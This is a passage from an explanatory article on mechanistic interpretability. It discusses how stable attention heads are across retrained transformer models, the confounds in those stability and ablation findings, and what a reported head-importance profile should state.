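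In a representative model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was widest in the 8- and 12-layer models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so most of the missing matches were not in other layers either.

Stability fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts. Part of the effect is probably arithmetic, because at the first position every head can attend only to the first token. A head that attends to the current token and one that attends to the previous token agree only at that position, so their similarity is 1 divided by the number of tokens, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty.

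Heads were more stable in the deeper models, and in all those without MLPs, when the models were trained with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, instead of Adam. Switching to AdamW had little effect on how well the models predicted text, so two models with similar performance can differ in how reproducible their heads are. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, which may explain why shrinking the weights helps.

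A high stability score can also come from heads that are easy to match. Suppose that, at some position, two heads each give 0.9 of their attention to the first token and 0.1 to different tokens. Their attention patterns at that position have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, although the heads may respond to different words. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resembled others in their layer more than heads in the middle layers did, so almost any head in those early and late layers would have had a close match.

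Two heads can have similar attention but write different things. Suppose we retrain the invented model and the attention weights stay the same, but the token that A reads now yields 3.33 in y and the token that B reads yields nothing. A then writes 3 to y, B writes nothing, and the answer's logit is still 1.8. Matching by attention would give both heads a stability of 1, even though they have exchanged roles. Comparing the OV circuits or the head outputs as well would reveal the change.

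Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream was more stable than the heads. They measured the stream with a different similarity score, one that ignores rotations, so the two sets of numbers aren't on the same scale.

### Do the unstable heads matter more?

Bali and colleagues found that in deeper layers, removing an unstable head did more damage than removing a more stable head from the same layer. They set the output of each head in the reference model to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Within each layer, they correlated these changes with the heads' stability, and the correlations tended to become more negative with depth.

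Bali and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. With only eight heads in a layer, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.38, positive or negative. The comparison also covers only heads in the same layer, so it doesn't show that the least stable heads are the most important in the model.

Attention sinks could also produce this pattern. Heads that attend mainly to the first token are easy to match and often write very little, so a few of them in a layer would make the stable heads look unimportant, whether or not the model's important mechanisms are hard to reproduce. Repeating the analysis without heads that have a small output norm would help separate these explanations.

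### What a reported profile should state

A profile is much easier to check and compare if it comes with the following information. The right-hand column gives an example for a removal profile on the IOI task.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 prompts from 15 templates, scored at the last token |
| Metric | Fall in the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's logit |
| Replacement value | The head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names, with all later components free to respond |
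| Spread across examples | Standard deviation over prompts, and a separate average for each template |
| Spread across seeds | Scores of the matched heads in each retrained model, and how the researcher matched them |

Heads with the same average contribution can behave differently. A head that adds 10 to a logit on one prompt in ten and nothing otherwise has the same average as a head that adds 1 every time, but their standard deviations are 3 and 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found high variation between individual inputs when it scored the connections in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. It also used the bootstrap, which resamples the same prompts with replacement, and found that the selected circuits changed from sample to sample. Bootstrapping a profile would show which heads stay in the top ten and which are there by chance.

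Researchers who report scores as percentages should also give the raw values. If the outputs for two prompts differ by only 0.1 logits and a patch changes the output by 0.3, the score is 300 per cent. Wu and colleagues traced the most extreme scores in their own tests to this kind of ratio, which grows when the model's normal response is small, rather than to faults in the circuits.

Few models come with several training runs, and retraining a large one just to check a profile is rarely affordable. Researchers can use the Pythia seeds to test whether a type of head recurs in small models. A report on a model with only one training run should state that the variation between seeds is unknown and that the head numbers apply only to that model.
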